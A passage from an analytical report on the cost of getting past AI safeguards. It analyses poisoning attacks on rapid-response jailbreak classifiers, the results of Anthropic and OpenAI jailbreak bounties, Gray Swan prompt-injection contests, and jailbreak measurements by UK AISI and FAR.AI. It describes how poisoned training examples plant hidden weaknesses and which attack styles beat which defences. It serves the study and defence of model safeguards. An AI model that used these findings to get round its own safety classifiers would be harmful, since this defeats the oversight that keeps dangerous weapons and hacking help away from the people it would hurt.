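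The first kind of damage was false positives on a subject or format that the attacker had chosen. In one test, the updated classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five such tests, it wrongly blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects. An attacker could therefore make a chatbot useless to one profession, and a developer that looked only at average refusal rates might not notice. The second kind was a hidden weakness that let through up to 96% of harmful requests containing a feature the attacker had chosen in advance. The classifier also let through many jailbreaks of the kinds it had just learned to block.

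Huang and colleagues built this system themselves, with Google's Gemini models writing the variants, so the percentages don't apply directly to any company's live pipeline. Anthropic uses the same basic method, though. Before publishing, Huang's team notified the developers it thought were affected. In Peng's main experiment, a single example was used to generate up to 1,000 variants, so one planted example could have even more influence there.

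The team tried two defences. The first, a model that screened each incoming example, missed 10.3% of the planted ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the others. An attacker who needed 18 planted examples to get through would have to submit about 175, which would be hard to do unnoticed. The second, a variant-writer that Meta had trained to resist this sort of manipulation, reduced the share of law questions wrongly blocked from 98% to zero. In both tests the planted examples were fixed in advance, and the team expects that an attacker who adapted to the defences would do better.

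Sangfor's system checks whether each generated sample really is harmful or harmless before training on it, which could offer further protection. Both attacks in *Rapid Poison* put harmless text into the training data under a harmful label. Sangfor's check directly addresses this mislabelling, but *Rapid Poison* tested two other defences instead. Retraining from scratch also lets Sangfor discard a bad update. Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation partly because they think it makes the system hard to corrupt, but they don't report testing this. Developers should also test each new classifier on many narrow subjects, since an average score would hide the failure on law.

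Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid-response system can't adapt fast, generalise well and resist corrupted data all at once. Their experiments show only that a standard system doesn't resist corrupted data. A developer could check the examples and test the result without making its patches much slower, because these steps take hours and Anthropic's report suggests that deployment can take days anyway.

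### Jailbreaks the developer never sees

Rapid response relies on the first few successful jailbreaks doing little harm. Peng and colleagues say it may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious damage, but that it suits threats where an attacker needs a long series of answers.

If an attacker keeps a jailbreak to herself, the developer may never see an example, and $k$ in the cost formula is then zero. Anthropic thinks a secret jailbreak is unlikely to get someone through a weapons project, because she would have to find it well before any of the bounty hunters or people who publish jailbreaks did. Buying a jailbreak would risk detection, and the seller's other customers would all have to keep it secret too.

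The argument is reasonable for a novice, who is unlikely to stay ahead of hundreds of specialists for months. It is weaker for a skilled group with an unusual method, and the evidence can't settle the matter because counts of jailbreaks leave out those that nobody has noticed. Patches for other people's jailbreaks might also block an attacker's own if it is similar, but the 15-fold cut in the success rate of altered attacks supports this only for variations on a strategy that the developer has already seen.

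## Bug bounties and mass red-teaming

A company can also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks it hasn't seen. The results are the closest thing to a public measurement of $F$, the cost of finding a first jailbreak. They give little information about the other costs, because testers attack with the company's permission and hardly have to deal with bans or patches.

### The private bounty on the prototype classifiers

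In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its unreleased safeguards. About 800 people applied. Sharma and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and they invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. They count 183 as active, meaning each sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

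Each tester got ten questions about CBRN weapons, a description of the safeguards, and access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype classifiers. The task was to find one jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points on the rubric as the helpful-only model's average answer. The payment rose with the number of questions answered. Testers learned which of their answers had passed, which a real novice wouldn't, and could then submit once more.

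Over two months, testers sent in 113 reports. The team set aside 28 that were irrelevant or that a later report had replaced. None of the other 85 had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report had answers to more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys.

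One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. It is fair to exclude this bug from a test of the classifiers, but an estimate of the whole system's security should include it, because an attacker can use a failure in any part.

The headline result that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on requiring answers to all ten questions. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that need only work on the vast majority of questions, and nine reports contained answers to seven, eight or nine. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

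Anthropic paid for partial successes and published their number. Sharma and colleagues argue that these successes looked better than they were. In most of the high-scoring reports, red-teamers had replaced the harmful question with a more innocent one and got a long, general answer that happened to mention many of the rubric's points. The team read such answers and found many of them much less useful than the helpful-only model's. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but the stricter count supports it.

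Testers got the model to answer the easiest question in more than 30 reports, but the hardest in only four. Since every question got at least a half-detailed answer, a group that pooled its jailbreaks could have covered all ten. The published totals don't include this case because they count each report or tester separately.

Sharma and colleagues also used the best tester's result to estimate how much the safeguards would hinder a real project. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of completing a 20-step project would be 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. Their model gives some credit for partial information, so its reduction is smaller, but it is still several orders of magnitude for long processes. They call the model illustrative. Its most doubtful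 assumption is that steps are independent, because a method that got six questions answered may well work on the next one if the questions are similar.

### How Anthropic counted the hours

Testers didn't record their hours, so the team estimated them from logs. It divided the two months into short intervals and counted a tester as working in any interval in which she sent a message. It chose the interval length that gave estimates closest to the hours 69 testers reported in a survey.

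The best estimate of the time testers spent is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore cautious. The testers may have overstated their hours, which would make all these numbers too high, although the team had told them that their pay for the survey didn't depend on the hours they reported.

### The public challenge of February 2025

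From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get through eight levels of one question each, and an automatic grader marked the answers as they went. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

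According to Anthropic, 339 people passed at least one level of its jailbreak challenge, holding over 300,000 chats and spending about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic classed another winner's jailbreak as borderline universal because he had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the jailbreak substantially for some others. The remaining two each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

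Differences between the two tests probably explain their different outcomes. The private bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and would have blocked almost anything near the subject. The public challenge covered only chemical weapons, the subject of the improved classifiers, which added very few refusals. The challenge probably used those classifiers, in which case attackers could try many more approaches without being blocked.

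The grader also helped the public participants. In the private bounty, a tester got feedback on one submission before the final one, while in the challenge participants could improve an answer until it passed. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a participant could spend days on one weakness without the risk of a patch. Anthropic found that correcting the grader's mistakes would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

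But chance could explain part of the difference, so the counts alone don't establish that the prototype was harder to break. If participants in both tests found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in a 4,720-hour bounty about 28% of the time.

Anthropic later described "a bug bounty program" in which testers found one universal jailbreak. That description matches the public challenge but omits the private bounty, in which testers found none.

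### Testing the later classifiers

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty that May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated classifier system around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It closed on 18 May, and testers moved on to the newly released Claude Opus 4. The announcement has no results, but Cunningham and colleagues later published results for a system with separate input and output classifiers that guarded the same model. They don't name the campaign, but it was probably this one.

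They gave testers eight CBRN questions and again counted an answer if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, and they count it as universal if it gets all eight. Their figures for four designs are:

| System and model it guarded | Queries sent by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
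|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system reported spending an average of 27 hours. The universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the single high-risk vulnerability in the newest system took 30.

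The 27-hour average for finding a universal jailbreak includes only the people who succeeded, so it understates the total time testers spent per jailbreak. Testers of the newest system spent 1,736 hours on 198,000 queries, or about 114 queries an hour. If testers of the oldest system worked at the same pace, their 695,000 queries took about 6,100 hours, and they found one universal jailbreak per 1,500 hours. A company can use the 27-hour average to estimate how long its system will last against one talented person, and the 1,500-hour rate to estimate how many jailbreaks a crowd will produce.

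The counts of high-risk vulnerabilities are also small. Testers found them in the newest system at about a quarter of the oldest system's rate, but a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally strong. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. A result this favorable to the newer designs would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger than the oldest, but poor evidence about which of the three is best.

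The tests also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer at least 75% as detailed as an unguarded model's. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. The better prizes and practice material should have made these systems look weaker, while the new questions could have made them look weaker or stronger.

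Testers sent 569,000 queries to the small-then-large design during its bounty and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest published case of a bounty missing universal jailbreaks that other testers could find.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

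OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties on biological and chemical questions. For ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and the prizes, with testing from 16 September 2025. It also required that the jailbreak not trigger OpenAI's moderation, so it couldn't win if the monitoring caught the model's answers.

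The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only OpenAI's desktop coding application and cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a permanent private programme, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In that announcement, OpenAI didn't disclose how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or whether anybody had ever won the $25,000. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract better testers, or because the new model is more dangerous and a jailbreak of it is worth more to the company. Without results, these bounties are evidence that OpenAI is looking for universal jailbreaks, but not of how hard they are to find.

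OpenAI's definition of a universal jailbreak is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because its bounties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 require a single prompt to work on every question from a fresh chat. Anthropic asks for a strategy, which leaves some room to adapt the wording, although Anthropic treated a jailbreak that needed large changes as borderline. Someone with a reliable method that takes ten minutes of adjustment per question would be a serious threat but might not win OpenAI's top prize.

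### Fable 5 and the programme that followed its return

Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours in which testers found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. But a jailbreak reported after the launch led to the model's suspension that month. The result Anthropic gave for the bounty covered only universal jailbreaks, so it offered little assurance about narrower ones.

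When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks. It accepts reports of any potential hacking jailbreak, to be graded on the draft severity scale, whereas the company's standing biology programme focuses mainly on universal ones. Out-of-scope reports include those about getting Claude to reveal its standing instructions, which Anthropic doesn't try to keep secret and publishes itself. The announcement doesn't include prize amounts or results.

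A formal programme also makes claims easier to check. In the 2024 private bounty, testers had to submit their message IDs so that the team could look up the exact exchange and regrade it. After a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said that the model hadn't produced some of the published answers and that the rest contained only general information, according to Kovacs. Readers who had seen only the screenshots couldn't tell who was right.

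### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs public red-teaming contests on its Arena website. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described their history to Fortune (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the first contest, in September 2024, participants jailbroke models from every company. They broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says the laboratories have since made their models substantially more robust. He is well placed to know, but his company sells testing to some of these laboratories.

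In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. New attack scenarios come out each week until 2 November. The contest is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post to hijack somebody else's AI agent. Its results will therefore have little bearing on how hard it is for a user to deliberately get forbidden answers from a model, and the $300,000 isn't comparable with the prizes for universal jailbreaks.

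Fredrikson also says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The most successful participant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the number of good testers is shrinking, a bounty that finds nothing in 2026 is weaker evidence than the same result in 2024.

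### What a null result proves

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that every hour of testing is as likely to produce one as any other. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, set this chance to 5% and solve for $\lambda$:

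$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If 3,000 hours of red-teaming produce no successful jailbreak, the statistical rule of three puts the rate of success below about one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, that much testing would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

When testers do find one jailbreak, the same reasoning gives about 4.7 in place of 3. The limits for the exercises with published hours are:

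| Exercise | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, prototype | 4,720 | 0 | one per 1,580 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Newest classifier system | 1,736 | 0 | one per 580 hours |
| Fable 5 before launch | 1,000 | 0 | one per 330 hours |

These limits are looser than the phrase "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" suggests. The oldest of Cunningham and colleagues' four systems had about one universal jailbreak per 1,500 hours of testing, if the estimate from its queries is right. A system no better than that would get through 1,736 hours without one about 32% of the time, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the newest system is an improvement. Its lower rate of high-risk vulnerabilities adds some evidence, but not much, because it is based on one finding.

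The limits also have to be weighed against the hours people will spend attacking a model after release. The public challenge drew 13,960 users in a week, most of whom had no prize in sight when it began. If a released model attracted 100,000 hours of attempts and the rate were one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, people would be expected to find 100. The real rate could be far lower, because the limit is only the highest rate that the bounty failed to rule out. But a 3,000-hour bounty cannot distinguish a system that will yield 100 jailbreaks after release from one that will yield none. To lower the limit to one per 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 hours of testing without a success, or about 150 people working full time for a year.

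### Whose hours, and how many in a row

All of this wrongly assumes that every hour of testing is equivalent. In the public challenge, the 339 people who passed the first level spent about 3,700 of the more than 10,000 hours. The other 13,600 or so spent over 6,000 hours without passing a single level. Counting everyone's time gives one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, while counting only the 339 gives one per 3,700. Anthropic uses the smaller group in its headline figures, which is the more cautious choice.

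The same problem exists within any group of testers. Suppose only 100 of a bounty's 3,000 hours came from people with the skill to find a universal jailbreak. A null result would then rule out only rates above one jailbreak per 33 hours for these people, so a specialist could still expect to find one within a working week. The expert red teamers who broke the small-then-large design after the bounty had failed presumably had this skill. A bounty could publish hours by level of experience to let readers calculate a separate limit for the best testers.

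Anthropic also chose its private testers partly for their ethical judgement. A company has little choice when it invites people to try to make a model answer questions about weapons, but the resulting testers differ from the attackers they are meant to represent. They were probably more skilled than most of those attackers.

Testers need persistence as well as skill. The private bounty's 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of building on earlier failures, as the one against the exchange classifier did, testers who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, however many hours they spend in total.

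All four winners of the public challenge finished in the last two days of seven, which supports the same conclusion. If successes were equally likely on every day, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Some of the delay may be due to the announcement of prizes on the third day, which probably brought in more serious competitors, and to the requirement that participants work through the levels in order. Still, the results look much more like people gradually learning to beat one unchanging system than like a fixed chance of winning per hour.

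Attackers learn about a system as they test it, so a null result is less reassuring to the developer. If the same people keep going, their next 3,000 hours may be more productive than the last 3,000. Patching helps because an attacker's accumulated knowledge loses some of its value whenever the classifiers change, though bounties on a fixed system can't measure how much.

### Prizes, payout rules and secrecy

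The private bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour and the public challenge about $15. With the $35,000 prize and a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,500 hours, the average tester could expect about $23 an hour before any partial rewards. A professional security tester can earn several times that. Some people take part for fun or reputation, and someone who expects to succeed in 27 hours would find $35,000 very attractive. But these sums mainly attract enthusiasts and people who are confident in their own skill, so a company that wants thousands of hours from established professionals would probably have to pay them for their time.

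Payout rules also affect what testers look for. In the private bounty, an answer with half the detail earned as much as a complete one, so testers had no financial reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have led testers to stronger attacks. The later bonus for answers with 75% of the detail corrects this modestly. Partial payments can also draw testers away from universal jailbreaks, because finding small weaknesses earns money more reliably. Anthropic shifted rewards from narrower jailbreaks towards universal ones for this reason.

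When a prize goes only to the first success, the other participants lose most of their reason to continue once somebody has won, so the number of successes no longer shows how common the weakness is. Anthropic reduced this effect in the public challenge by paying all four winners, but it had promised only two prizes, and participants couldn't know in advance that it would pay more. A company that wants to estimate how common a weakness is should pay for every independent discovery.

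Secrecy terms reduce the number of people who take part, because researchers who need publications, or who enjoy showing off their jailbreaks online, give up a lot by joining. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules of its permanent biology bounty, requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or disclose the test questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may use and publish everything they submit.

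There are good reasons for these confidentiality terms, since novices could copy a published jailbreak and the questions would be useless for testing once everybody had seen them. But the terms also make the company the only source of results. Outsiders learned that the oldest of the four systems had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities because Anthropic chose to publish that in January 2026, in a paper about its replacement. If companies publish successes sooner and more fully than failures, the public record will make the systems look more secure than they are. Companies could reduce this risk by announcing, before each bounty starts, the date on which they will publish the hours spent testing, the number of reports and the results.

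### Jailbreaks that testers sell or keep

A bounty counts only the jailbreaks that people report. If $q$ is the share of finders who report what they found, the limit becomes

$$\lambda_{95} \approx \frac{3}{qT}$$

With 3,000 hours and no reports, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours if every finder reports, one per 500 if half do, and one per 100 if only one in ten does. A company can raise $q$, the share of successes it learns about, by searching the test traffic for unreported ones. Anthropic gives testers a special version of the model reserved for authorised attacks, which should make this search easier. One aim of its programme is to test whether its monitoring notices the weaknesses they find. The search fails if the monitoring doesn't recognise a successful answer, or if a tester finishes the work on an ordinary account.

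Someone with a working jailbreak will compare the reward with what else the jailbreak could bring them. $35,000 or $50,000 is a lot of money for most people, and they would prefer a legal sale to the same sum from a criminal. Jailbreaks for biological weapons have few buyers, and dealing with those buyers is extremely dangerous, so $q$ is probably high. $q$ is probably lower for hacking, because criminals could earn more than the prize from one successful theft. The same null result is therefore less reassuring about hacking than about biology.

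A tester may also wait for a better offer. OpenAI applied its new $50,000 reward to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. Anyone who had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in May and kept quiet until 9 July could therefore have earned twice as much, if nobody else had reported it and OpenAI hadn't fixed it. A jailbreak may also work on the next model, when a new bounty opens. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, which makes waiting riskier because another tester might report the same one first.

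## Hours and dollars needed by outside testers

The companies that sell the models ran most of these bounties and decided which results to publish. Two organisations that don't sell models have also estimated $F$, the time or money needed to find a first jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours its experts need, and FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of an automated search.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

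The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time this took varied greatly.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On one, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers to forbidden biology questions, using a weakness that was already public. On the other, it took more than seven hours and a newly developed universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much work for an attack that performed about as well. The institute attributes this kind of progress to extra layers, including real-time monitoring like Anthropic's classifiers and quicker fixes for universal jailbreaks. That is plausible, but a comparison of two whole systems can't separate the effect of the layers from that of other differences.

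The institute doesn't name the systems or their makers, so the 40 can't be read as any one company's rate of improvement. The institute also warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and subjects measured.

Two searches are also a tiny sample. Suppose that each figure comes from a single search, and that an expert is as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other. The times for two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time, and the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 1,600. These assumptions probably exaggerate the role of luck, since experts learn as they go. A public trick was enough to break one system, while the other required a new invention, which is further evidence that one was stronger. So the better-protected system was very probably harder to break, but the size of the difference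 is unknown.

Seven hours is also only one working day. In the earlier example of the cost formula, the attacker spent 25 hours just using her jailbreak. For an expert, finding a jailbreak may be one of the smaller parts of the work, and later patches and bans may matter more. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Even the people who won Anthropic's bounty on its older classifiers reported an average of 27 hours.

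A jailbroken model keeps most of its ability. The forbidden information that the institute's jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This is consistent with *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which measured a loss of under 5%.

### Why some systems take longer

Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The UK AI Security Institute also found that a single model was much harder to break on biology than on other subjects. Companies often build monitoring for only one kind of misuse, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard without annoying ordinary users. The testers also found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

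More capable models aren't necessarily safer. The institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they had resisted attacks in a public contest run with Gray Swan. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). A capable model may be easier to attack if it understands disguised requests that a weaker monitoring model can't. Davies likewise attributes the gains to investment in engineering rather than greater intelligence.

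The contest measured the average success rate of a collection of attacks, not the hours needed for a universal jailbreak. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that strong safeguards depend on a company's decision to invest in them, and that some companies have invested much more than others.

### Six hours for GPT-5.5, and hours again for GPT-5.6

In spring 2026, the institute's researchers tested the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carried out over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the researchers couldn't check how well the final safeguards worked.

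The updates may well have blocked the jailbreak, but the only outside organization known to have broken these safeguards in that round couldn't confirm the fix. Companies tend to test their own patches with attacks they already know about.

The institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 over several rounds of testing, often within hours. OpenAI changed the system between rounds, and the institute jailbroke it again each time. OpenAI reports that some of these jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch. The institute expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

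These rounds come close to measuring $S$, the cost of a substitute after a patch, which is harder to observe than $F$. This team often took a few hours to find a substitute. That weakens a defence that relies on patches, although the published account leaves out how broad the changes between rounds were.

OpenAI responds that the testers had privileged access. They could read the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations, had the exact wording of its policy, and saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Such access surely helps. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, an attack worked less than half as often when the researchers had to develop it without access to the target.

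That result comes from a small laboratory system, and nobody can convert it into hours of work on GPT-5.6. Real attackers also have advantages the institute lacks, such as months of time and no need to stop when a model launches. OpenAI could measure the value of the extra information by giving it to one of two equally skilled teams and giving the other only an ordinary account.

OpenAI gave the same access to four private testing firms, which worked for more than a month from 3 June, and it says it dealt with everything they found before launch. Generous access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but it makes their hours a poor estimate of what an outsider would need.

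OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost over $700,000 at an assumed price of $1 an hour. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak from this search solved 10% of the hacking tasks in CyberGym, and after further changes it solved none. The institute's testers, meanwhile, were finding jailbreaks within hours. We evidently can't infer much about the cost of one kind of search from the cost of another, and the same caution applies to FAR.AI's dollar figures.

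### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that software could combine them. There are more than 100 million possible combinations. The team tried 1,500 of them on each model, 1,000 picked at random by software and 500 put together by one experienced red teamer.

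The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were plainly malicious.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. This definition is looser than the one in Anthropic's bounties, which required answers to every question, but FAR.AI's list of questions is much longer.

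An answer counted only if it passed three automatic checks. It had to be helpful, it had to address the original request, and it had to contain at least half of the harmful details on a rubric. These are the results for the newest model from each company:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
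|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the price of testing one combination divided by the share of combinations that work. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 worked, so $58 pays for about 16 tries at a little under $4 each. On Gemini, it was one in 56, at about $5 each. (This is only approximate, because FAR.AI also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.)

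FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in all five domains. The technical report requires a jailbreak to be universal in only one. A jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24 on Grok 4.5.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert red teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. An attacker with that much experience would therefore spend much less on queries than the amounts in the table. The expert's attacks did best against the same models and domains where random search did best, so random search is a reasonable guide to which safeguards are weaker, even though it greatly understates how often a skilled person would get through.

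### What the automatic grader missed

To check the grader, FAR.AI staff read 600 answers. The grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge there may be more jailbreaks than they counted.

The grader's misses matter because a jailbreak must score at least 54 out of 72 requests, or 75%, to count. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 would score about 55, and one that worked on 65 would score about 50 and wouldn't count. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successes, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would usually fall short. In hacking, the grader missed only 11.4%.

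The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the previous Grok model, Grok 4.3. On Grok 4.5 it recorded none in biology, but at least about as many as before in each of the other domains. The improvement in biology is probably real, since the team used the same grader for both models. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in hacking, and this also applies to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

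The grader also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the leaderboard measures how often safeguards fail rather than how much help an attacker would get. The gap between the models is too large for either problem to reverse the ranking. The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own ranking when it added them in August.

### Why $14,000 is a floor for one kind of search

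FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no success rate from which to calculate the cost of finding one. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. An attacker using the same random search would probably have to spend at least that much, if the search can find a universal jailbreak at all.

The rule of three from the bounties applies here too. Testing 1,000 random combinations without a success rules out only success rates above about three in 1,000. If one combination in 10,000 worked, there would be about 10,000 universal jailbreaks among the 100 million combinations, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 90% of the time.

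The floor also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 10,000 random combinations and still found nothing, the floor would have been about ten times higher with the same safeguards. The "more than a hundredfold" difference that FAR.AI reports is between Grok 4.5's measured price and this minimum, so the true difference for this kind of search could be much larger. Gemini's price is at least 50 times lower than the floor.

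More importantly, the figure covers only attacks that FAR.AI wrote in advance. The team left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues write that such automated searches, including one that Davies and several co-authors published in February 2026, can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. These searches must query the target repeatedly, which gives the developer a chance to ban the accounts involved.

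This largely explains why the institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round while FAR.AI found nothing. The institute's experts could see far more than an ordinary user, and they adapted to what they saw. They also tested long hacking tasks, while FAR.AI sent a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. FAR.AI also tested later, in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported before the 9 July launch.

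The same thing happened with GPT-5.5. The institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in the spring, and FAR.AI found none in the week of 29 June. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's floor for the newer model. Some of the difference comes from the privileged access, and some from years of practice that the hourly rate only partly reflects. An attacker who can hire the right person would probably pay less than $14,000.

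FAR.AI's result is still informative about less skilled attackers. Some of the tricks that worked on the weaker models take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Someone who collects such tricks and combines them at random is much closer to the novice in most safety cases than a government red team is, and would probably fail against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also made the attack somewhat easier by screening both models at a medium level of reasoning, since models generally become harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

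### A minimum standard

To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a developer must stop the 67 techniques in its test, and easily found combinations of them, from working reliably. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it has a weakness that the developer's competitors already know how to fix.

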